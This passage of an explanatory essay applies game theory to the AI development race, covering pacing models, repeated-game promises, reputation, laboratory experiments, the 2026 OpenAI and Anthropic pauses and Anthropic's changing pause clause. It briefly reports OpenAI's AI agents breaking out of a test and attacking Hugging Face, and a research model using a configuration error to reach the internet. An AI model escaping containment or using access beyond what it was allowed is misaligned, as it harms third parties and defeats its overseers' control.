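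*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which might stand for progress in making AI systems controllable, rises at a fixed speed g. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both stay exactly at the safety threshold, there is no danger, but profits grow at only g(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If racing carries a constant yearly disaster rate λ, the two firms together do better by staying at the threshold when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). For example, if profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety advances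 at half of top speed, staying at the threshold lowers growth by five percentage points, which is worthwhile for the firms if the disaster rate is at least 5% a year.

Each firm also wants to pull ahead and take business from the other, so the two may not do what is best for them jointly. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low and is not an equilibrium when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. The firms in their model care only about profit, and firms that also cared about harm to the public would find pacing easier to sustain.

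In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is far enough above the threshold stops and waits, but a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. A rival that speeds up during a leader's pause may therefore still be willing to slow down once it draws level.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, since a firm could then build a large lead before its rival noticed. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that information was dangerous. The findings differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that breaks away, but only if they notice in time.

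Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race among three developers. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Going faster improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe in which all three would lose everything they had at stake. Each developer ignores the others' losses.

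The race covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4%. Requiring every developer to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the probability only to 53.6%.

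Gan finds that if one developer adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down too, but not as much. Caution is therefore a weak complement, and Gan warns that with a different prize structure rivals might not slow down at all. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of rivals' reactions than of how large those reactions would be.

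In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game also responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of one such race. A safe move costs money and takes a company forward by 1, while an unsafe move takes it forward by 1.5 but raises its chance of a setback if it wins. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be.

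If real developers behaved like those players, a pause might make the rival that takes the lead more cautious but tempt the developer that paused to cut corners when it resumed. In this game, though, the setback affects only a winner, so the players had no shared disaster to fear.

### Does a lone pause leave the least careful in front?

Anthropic defended the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy by arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on how much of its lead the careful developer loses and on what its rival does.

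Suppose a cautious developer has a 0.6 chance of being the first to build a dangerous system, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A careless rival has a 0.4 chance of being first and a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it is. The total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. If the cautious developer pauses, its chance of causing a disaster if it is first falls to 2%, but its chance of being first falls to 0.3 and the rival's rises to 0.7. If the rival doesn't react, the total risk rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%.

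| | Cautious developer's chance of being first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.6 | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Pause, rival unchanged | 0.3 | 2% | 20% | 14.6% |
| Pause, rival hurries | 0.3 | 2% | 25% | 18.1% |
| Pause, rival takes more care | 0.3 | 2% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Short pause, rival unchanged | 0.55 | 2% | 20% | 10.1% |

The long pause lowers total risk only if it brings the rival's risk below about 14.9%. Anthropic's argument is sound if the rival is this careless and caution is a substitute or only a weak complement.

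But the same arithmetic shows when the argument fails. If the pause leaves the cautious developer with more than a 0.5 chance of being first, the total falls even if the rival does nothing. If the rival's initial risk had been below 8%, even the long pause would have lowered the total. A developer that uses this argument against pausing should therefore say how far ahead it is and how dangerous it thinks its rivals are. It has a commercial reason to underestimate its lead and overestimate the danger from others.

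### The pauses of 2026

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no developer had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (reported in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). OpenAI had already paused some of its work after its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

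Six days later, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match this, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides but said it would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh record that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for an international slowdown.

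OpenAI paused first, after one of its research models used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). It also barred internet access in the systems it used for training.

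OpenAI had been training again for three weeks when it announced on October 23 that it had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that had slowed down to match OpenAI would have kept waiting during those weeks. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not given a figure.

Anthropic's delay, from November to January, was longer but narrower. It applied only to pretraining, and Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up part of the lost time. Meanwhile, Anthropic began moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic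 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but the other accounts describe a delay in training.

Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", according to the Associated Press. He said American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The Associated Press also reported a recent estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay would sacrifice roughly as much progress as a 12-week delay would have the year before, although research that continued during the delay would recover some of it.

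Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The wait is meant to give researchers time to study the new model before it is used to develop its successor. Anthropic can still use older models for that research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers, so Anthropic has adopted about a fifth of that on its own. A developer would make that choice if it thought a short wait would barely affect its competitive position but a long one would put it too far behind unless its rivals waited too.

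### What the other developers did

OpenAI responded within hours of Amodei's November announcement. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI systems should surpass people, and said that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI did not announce a matching delay in that statement. It complained of having to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and wanted shared standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind. Developers would ask for shared standards in a stag hunt, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would all benefit from a rule that bound everyone.

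Some of OpenAI's other steps came too early to be a reaction. It published a new framework for managing safety throughout a model's life on November 18, and Pachocki proposed a common measure of AI progress on November 22, as InfoQ's Chinese-language report *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) notes. In early December, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. The model's release is poor evidence that OpenAI sped up when Anthropic slowed down, because developers plan and train such models months in advance.

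Google did not sound as if it planned to slow down. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, called being at the frontier "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He said that AI was speeding up Google's development of new models, but that people would still oversee the process. Press reports of the interview appeared on November 30, before news of Anthropic's delay, so he was not responding to the delay. Google's Neon model came out in November, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), and was already in use when he gave the interview, so its release is not evidence of a response either. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory when he backed pacing in September, so his support did not commit Google to anything.

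Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. He argued that each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026) and that developers already had strong commercial and legal reasons to do so. Meta itself had delayed its Muse model for months (Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). In terms of the payoff table, Zuckerberg thinks a developer does worse by releasing an unsafe model, whatever its competitors do. That is plausible for faults that would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, but less plausible for a disaster that mostly harms other people or is too large for the company to pay for.

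Musk's support for pacing was a statement about the industry, and xAI later signed a voluntary White House accord on safety audits with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan argues that each developer still has as much to gain from going faster as before.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". His prediction came before either company's pause. By early December there was no public sign that a Chinese developer, or Google, Meta or xAI, had rescheduled a training run in response to Anthropic. But only a few days had passed, and a company could do so without telling anyone.

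### The race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is a theory that caution is a complement, meaning that one developer's caution leads its rivals to be more cautious. In this theory, competition for recruits spreads responsible practices, rivals can copy safety techniques that a company publishes, and detailed risk reports help the public hold all developers to account. Amodei says "race to the top" does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

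Amodei concedes that staying in front to gain more influence over rivals also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

The embedded evaluators are his best example from 2026, since OpenAI promised within a day to match Anthropic. Influence also ran the other way. InfoQ points out that in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei credits OpenAI with starting to assess the risks of its internal training and use of models that summer, before Anthropic announced similar steps. Both cases concern practices that burden a developer much less than a long delay would. OpenAI did stop training in September, but because of its own security failure rather than Anthropic's example.

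Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's strategy draws others into both races at once. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still far from safe enough. He also argues that if a company can pull others upwards from second place, as Amodei admits, it has less need to race for first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives some support to the worry about standards. He wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

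Other critics doubt the companies' motives. One user quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking federal protection from competition with Google, open-source developers and China. A company that expected to lose a race would have a selfish reason to propose slowing it down. But Anthropic delayed its own model without any promise that others would wait, so the delay could have helped its rivals.

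Amodei still opposes a complete halt to AI development. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of powerful AI are great, and that it can be built safely, although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do, so Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined it. A promise from others could answer Amodei's objection only if he says yes, because he would then be objecting to pausing alone.

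## How repeated dealings sustain or erode promises

AI developers release new models every few months, so a company that presses on today will face the same rivals again over its next model. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma from the first section, pressing on is each developer's best choice whatever the other does. But if the same two developers play many rounds, each can base its later choices on what the other did earlier, and holding back can then be in a developer's interest even if nobody enforces it.

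### The threat of a race

In the table, each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both press on. If only one presses on, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both adopt the grim trigger strategy, holding back until either one presses on and then pressing on forever.

A developer that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round. One that breaks it gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, so it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. Which is better depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight it puts on the next round's payoff relative to this one's. Keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

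δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Both developers therefore keep holding back if each values the next round at least half as much as the present one. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year easily meets this condition, because its discount factor is about 0.91 for rounds a year apart.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the argument holds only if the players cannot foresee a last round. If both developers knew that the tenth round was the last, they would press on in it because they would have no future cooperation to lose. By backward induction, they would then press on in every earlier round too.

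### The folk theorem

The formal result that repetition can support cooperation is called the folk theorem because game theorists had long taken the idea for granted. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) discusses a version in which very patient players can sustain almost any combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that the game's outcomes can produce it and each player gets more than it could secure alone.

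A developer in the table can always secure 1 by pressing on. An average of 3 each is therefore possible, but much less attractive arrangements are possible too. For example, A might hold back in every round while B holds back only in every second round. A would then average 1.5 and B 4. A would accept this if the alternative were a permanent race worth 1. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the developers are.

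Benoît and Krishna (1996) reviewed the folk theorems and describe the set of possible outcomes as "essentially unrestricted". Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. As in the stag hunt, each developer may race only because it expects the other to. A published promise can help by showing which of the many possible patterns of behavior a developer means to follow.

The theorem also covers only the players' own payoffs. Economists have often used repeated games to explain cartels, whose members cooperate at their customers' expense. Two AI developers could just as well settle into both skipping an expensive safeguard.

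### Slow detection, large prizes and final rounds

The grim trigger calculation assumes that a rival notices a broken promise after one round. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 in each round before the race begins. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5, so a delay of four rounds requires a discount factor of about 0.84. Detection could easily be slow. Even OpenAI's return to training in October 2026 became public only three weeks later, though the company had no reason to hide it.

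A larger prize for pressing on also makes the promise harder to keep. If pressing on alone is worth 9 instead of 5, the developers need a discount factor of at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. The minimum is the same even if the prize is that large in only one round, because a developer that breaks its promise in that round faces the same race afterwards.

In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) studied firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement. When demand is strong, a firm that undercuts the others gains more than usual, so the firms do best to lower their prices somewhat. This makes undercutting less tempting, and the arrangement survives.

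Developers could similarly agree to weaken their rule for one round when the stakes rise. With a discount factor of 0.6, a developer would lose the equivalent of 3 from a permanent race, so the threat of one deters it from breaking the rule for any immediate gain up to 3. A prize of 9 offers a gain of 6, which is too large for the threat to deter. If complying with the weaker rule is worth 2 and breaking it is worth 5, the gain is only 3, and the developers can return to the full rule afterwards. A developer that relaxes its policy just as the stakes rise may therefore be preserving the arrangement, although it will appear to be abandoning it. However, the weaker rule applies when the danger may be greatest.

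Evidence on this theory from ordinary industries is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner thought it fitted American railways in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions. But it found that prices in industries with high profit margins tended to move against the business cycle more than other prices, as the theory predicts.

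Market growth can make cooperation easier to sustain. If all four payoffs grow by 10% a round, the future matters more and the required discount factor falls to about 0.45. Cooperation is harder to sustain when today's prize is large compared with what cooperation will be worth later.

The game may also end after each round with probability h. A developer then multiplies its discount factor by 1 − h, because it may never reach the next round. With h = 0.2, the developer needs a discount factor of 0.63.

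Developers have more reason to worry about an ending that a broken promise could cause. Suppose pressing on alone gives a developer a probability w of winning for good, in which case it gets 5 in every later round and never faces the race. The promise now holds only if δ(1 − w) is at least 0.5. At w = 0.25, the discount factor must be at least 0.67. Once w reaches 0.5, no amount of patience is enough. A developer that believes the first company to build a superhuman system will lead permanently has no reason to fear its rivals' response in the next round.

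| Situation | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Rival notices after one round | 0.50 |
| Rival notices after four rounds | 0.84 |
| Temptation of 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 |
| 20% chance each round that the game ends | 0.63 |
| 25% chance that a breach wins for good | 0.67 |
| Temptation of 9, noticed after four rounds, 5% chance each round that the game ends | 0.98 |

Slow detection and the chance that the contest will end do more damage together than separately. At a 10% annual discount rate, a company gives a payoff one year away a weight of 0.91, so the original promise would hold even if detection were delayed by a year. But if the company also thinks there is a 5% chance each month that the contest will end, the weight falls to 0.49 and the promise no longer holds.

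### False alarms

Rivals may also see signs of cheating when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has produced too much or that demand is weak. The members have to respond to low prices with a period of heavy competition, because otherwise each of them would overproduce. They do this even though in equilibrium they can all work out that nobody cheated.

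The same reasoning applies under imperfect monitoring, in which developers see only noisy signs of whether others kept their promises. Suppose two developers each have a discount factor of 0.9 and watch for the same public sign of a breach, such as reports of a secret training run. The sign appears 10% of the time when both keep their promises and 90% of the time when one breaks its promise.

It takes two rounds of racing after each alarm to deter a breach. False alarms then cause the developers to race about a sixth of the time, even though neither ever breaks its promise. Allowing for discounting, each gets the equivalent of 2.7 a round, compared with about 2.05 if they raced forever after the first alarm. If better monitoring cut false alarms to 1% of the time, the developers would race in only about one round in fifty.

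### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

A developer that punishes a rival by racing also lowers its own payoff from 3 to 1, so it may be unwilling to follow through when the time comes.

According to Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper on the folk theorem, James Friedman had earlier relied on a punishment that each player would carry out if it expected the others to. After any breach, all players return permanently to the equilibrium of the single-round game. A player who expects the others to keep to that equilibrium does best to keep to it too. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, considered a wider range of punishments, including ones that the punisher would rather not carry out. These work because players also punish anyone who departs from a punishment.

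Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) examined how, in such punishment schemes, the punisher may act only because the original offender would otherwise punish it for being lenient. Among AI developers, this would mean that a company caught breaking its promise would penalize its rival for forgiving it, which is hard to imagine.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that if players can talk to each other, one could suggest after a breach that they overlook it and go on cooperating. Both would be better off than in a permanent race. But if each player expects the other to agree to this, the threat of a race won't deter either of them from a breach.

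Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never puts the players in a position that both would swap for another position in the same plan. To meet this condition, a punishment has to hurt the offender without making the punisher worse off. In one such punishment from the table, after A breaks its promise, A holds back for a round while B presses on, and then both go back to holding back. A gets 0 in that round and B gets 5, so B does not want to skip the punishment.

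A gains 2 by breaking its promise and loses 3 in the next round, so this penance is enough to deter A if its discount factor is at least two thirds. If A refuses to do its penance, it gets 1 instead of 0 in that round but still has to do the penance in the following one, which leaves it worse off overall.

Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and corrected it with slightly stricter conditions. The mistake doesn't affect this example, which can be checked by hand. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that very patient players can reach an efficient outcome of this kind in nearly all two-player games. The chance to renegotiate therefore need not destroy cooperation, but it rules out some of the threats that might support cooperation.

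An AI company that had secretly trained a model past an agreed limit would do penance by stopping and letting its rival catch up. This is probably less dangerous than a race between them, but the rival would still be advancing. The public would bear part of the risk, but Farrell and Maskin's condition covers only the two players' interests. An offender already far enough ahead to win would also have no reason to accept the penance.

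Punishing a rival by racing is even worse for the public, and the developers most worried about safety are the least likely to do it. Suppose a developer fears an accident so much that a race is worth −1 to it instead of 1. If its rival presses on, the developer does better by holding back, which is worth 0. A rival that knows this can press on without fearing that the developer will race.

Other developers could instead try to penalize only the offender by excluding it from exchanges of safety research, recruiting its unhappy employees, or telling customers and regulators what it had done. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single penalty in the next round would deter a breach if it reduced the offender's payoff by a little over 2.2. Exposing an offender takes little effort, so a threat to do so is easier to believe than a threat to race. But some penalties aimed at one company would still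 harm others. If developers stopped warning an offender about security flaws, for example, attackers might find it easier to steal its models.

### Reputation

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer knows the other's payoffs. But outsiders usually don't know whether a developer will keep a costly promise, and the developer can exploit that uncertainty.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, studied reputation in repeated dealings with the example of a chain store. The chain has shops in many towns, and in each town in turn a local competitor decides whether to open. The chain loses more by fighting a price war than by sharing the market. It would share the last town, so by backward induction it should share every town, and all the competitors should open. But suppose the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain likes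 to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because giving way once would show everyone that it is ordinary. It stops pretending only near the end.

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine worked out how much such a reputation must be worth to a patient player facing a series of opponents who each play once. Recruits and customers are roughly like those opponents. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses a small game that fits them well. In each pair of payoffs, the developer's comes first and the recruit's second.

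| | Recruit trusts | Recruit doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer presses on** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the developer does better by pressing on, whether or not the recruit trusts it, so the recruit doesn't trust it and both get a payoff of 1. A recruit will trust the developer if the developer is at least 50% likely to hold back.

Now suppose recruits think there is a 1% chance that the developer always keeps its word. A recruit who doesn't trust the developer must think it less than 50% likely to hold back. If it holds back anyway, later recruits at least double their estimate of the chance that it always keeps its word, because a developer of that kind was certain to hold back. Six doublings raise the estimate from 1% to 64%, and every later recruit will then trust the developer. A developer that always holds back can therefore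 face distrust in at most six rounds.

With a discount factor of 0.99, this guarantees the developer an average of at least 1.88 a round, even if all the distrust comes at the beginning. If recruits had started with a 0.1% chance instead of 1%, the distrust could last nine rounds instead of six, so even a very small initial chance is useful. Impatience matters more, because with a discount factor of 0.8 the guarantee is only about 0.52, less than the 1 the developer could get by pressing on without trust.

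This result depends on frequent tests. A pause clause may go years without a trigger, and outsiders learn little when a developer holds back with no reason to press on, or does something an opportunist would also have done. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a developer always keeps its word, and then it delays a model. If an opportunist would have delayed it too 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 24%. If an opportunist would have done so 20% of the time, it rises to 56%. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 may have built reputation in this way, but the size of the gain depends on what outsiders think the companies gave up.

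In Fudenberg and Levine's argument, every test also has the same stakes. An opportunistic developer that expects one enormous prize can keep its promises while less is at stake, benefit from being trusted, and break its word when the prize arrives. Until then, its record would look exactly like that of a developer that always kept its promises.

### Long-lived rivals and fading reputations

A rival developer is harder to influence than a recruit. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) describes short-lived players as unconcerned about the future, so each makes the best choice for the present round. A rival that expects to meet the developer again may choose differently. Even if it is nearly sure that the developer will hold back, it might worry about the consequences of changing its own behaviour, or it might give something up now to influence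 later rounds.

Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that a patient player can still be sure of the full benefit of a reputation against a long-lived opponent, but only if the two players' interests conflict in a particular way and the opponent is much less patient. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas later found that when both sides are equally patient, a small chance that a player is the committed type may guarantee that player almost nothing. Competing AI developers are probably about equally patient, so the strong results for recruits don't carry over to them.

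The kind of reputation matters too. In the original prisoner's dilemma, if A is known always to hold back, B does best by pressing on in every round. A would do better with a reputation for holding back only while B does. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance of facing such a conditional cooperator can produce cooperation in the early rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end. Recruits may prefer a developer that is careful whatever its competitors do, so the reputation that attracts them may not restrain competitors.

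Cripps and colleagues found a further weakness when outsiders see only noisy signs of what a developer does. In their game, a recruit sees a good sign with probability p if the developer holds back and q if it presses on. If recruits know what kind of developer it is, a patient developer can get at most 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q) a round. This limit is 1.875 if the signs are right 90% of the time, but 1.25 if they are right only 70% of the time. If there is a small chance that the developer always holds back, a patient enough developer can be sure of an average close to 2, but Cripps and colleagues show that this advantage doesn't last.

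A good reputation wears away because it makes occasional cheating less damaging. Suppose outsiders are 99% sure that a developer always keeps its word, that signs of whether it has done so are right 90% of the time, and that outsiders would expect an ordinary developer to break its word half the time. One bad sign lowers their confidence only to about 95%, since they assume it was probably a false alarm. If they had started at 50%, the same sign would have lowered it to 17%. A trusted developer therefore loses very little by cheating once, so an ordinary one will cheat from time to time. After enough bad signs, outsiders work out that it is ordinary. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004) extends the result to a long-lived opponent that keeps its opinion private, which is closer to the position of a competing developer.

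A developer's reputation could last if outsiders could see everything the developer did, because a single breach would destroy it. It can also last if the developer may change. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputation need a source of new uncertainty, such as a chance that the player's character changes. Google DeepMind's change of leadership in August 2026 shows how this might happen at an AI company. Outsiders who know that the next chief executive may behave differently never become completely sure of the company, so it has to keep proving itself.

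The fading may also be too slow to matter. The theorem is about the long run, and a developer's most important decisions could come before outsiders have seen enough bad signs to change their minds.

### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by paying volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which takes the place of the discount factor. When it ends, the volunteers start again with new partners. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; published 2018) combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people and 157,170 choices.

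Players needed practice before the prospect of future rounds made much difference to how they played. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the combined data to estimate how often players would cooperate in the first round under one set of payoffs.

| Probability of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

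The theory correctly predicted the games in which cooperation would collapse. By the seventh game, only 14% of players cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49% when it could. The condition δ ≥ 0.5 is therefore a better predictor of when developers' restraint will fail than of when it will succeed.

Players also cared about what they would lose if they cooperated and their partner didn't. The grim trigger condition leaves out this loss because it assumes the other player will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette considered a player who thinks the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. With the payoffs in the first section's table, such a player should cooperate only if the discount factor is at least 0.6.

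| Discount factor | Confidence needed that the rival follows the grim trigger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 14% |

In games that passed this stricter test, 63% of players cooperated in the opening round by the fifteenth game, compared with 20% in games that failed it. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation rates only where players needed very little confidence in each other. Hardly anyone cooperated in one game where cooperation was an equilibrium but cooperating alone was extremely costly. Anthropic weakened its pause clause because of the disadvantage of pausing alone, and the experiments suggest that this kind of disadvantage deters players even when mutual restraint is possible.

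People carried their past experience over to new partners. Those whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of their next game, which was usually with someone else. A developer that keeps its promise might therefore encourage caution in companies it has no direct dealings with, and one that breaks its promise might discourage it.

Most players cooperated because they expected to gain from it. Those who were altruistic in other tests were no more likely to cooperate in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and players who knew they were in the last round were more likely to defect. These were mostly small-stakes games between two people in equal positions, and neither could win so completely that the other could not respond. Developers who expect a decisive winner are more like the players who knew they were in the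 last round.

When players could see each other's choices clearly, most used one of three simple strategies: always defect, the grim trigger, or tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Noise, such as a computer reversing each choice with a probability of one in eight in one experiment, made players more patient. Many waited for two or three signs of defection before they retaliated, or went back to cooperating after punishing their partner for a while. In several of these experiments, players cooperated in the first round about as often as they did without noise, although in some of them few pairs were still cooperating at the end.

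Another experiment tested whether players avoid punishments that they would both want to cancel. Partners could see whether a joint project had succeeded but not how hard the other had worked, and they could agree on plans that nobody enforced. According to renegotiation theory, players given the option of medium effort should have settled for it, because the harsher punishments needed to support high effort would no longer be believable, but they rarely did. However, where the theory favoured short punishments, the players who cooperated were more likely to forgive.

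## Promises that depend on what competitors do

A developer that is afraid of holding back alone can promise to hold back if its rivals do. This is a conditional commitment, a promise whose content depends on what other parties do or promise. In the first section's table, a developer that holds back while its rival presses on gets 0. A conditional commitment spares it that outcome and gives the rival something to gain by holding back. But the developer has to find out what its rival is doing, and it can treat any doubt as a reason to press on.

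OpenAI added a condition about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Anthropic went further in February 2026, replacing its general promise to pause with promises that apply only in certain competitive situations.

### How Anthropic's pause clause changed

In version 1.0 of the RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models "outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a test gave a warning before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were in place, unless it investigated and found that the warning was a false alarm. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

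In version 1.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic rejected the argument that its models needed less protection if other companies' models were just as dangerous. It wrote in a footnote that a model might need less protection if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But if competitors' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

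The 2023 policy made one exception for a reckless competitor. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so carelessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help with the defence. It would do so only after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

By March 2025 Anthropic had changed its position on ordinary competitors. Under a footnote in version 2.1, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. The rationale is that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the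 US government to act.

The main text of version 2.1 was still strict. If Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would not train any model as capable until the company's security was good enough. In version 2.2, two months later, Anthropic still introduced the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic mentioned only in the footnotes of version 2.1 that this commitment might depend on other companies.

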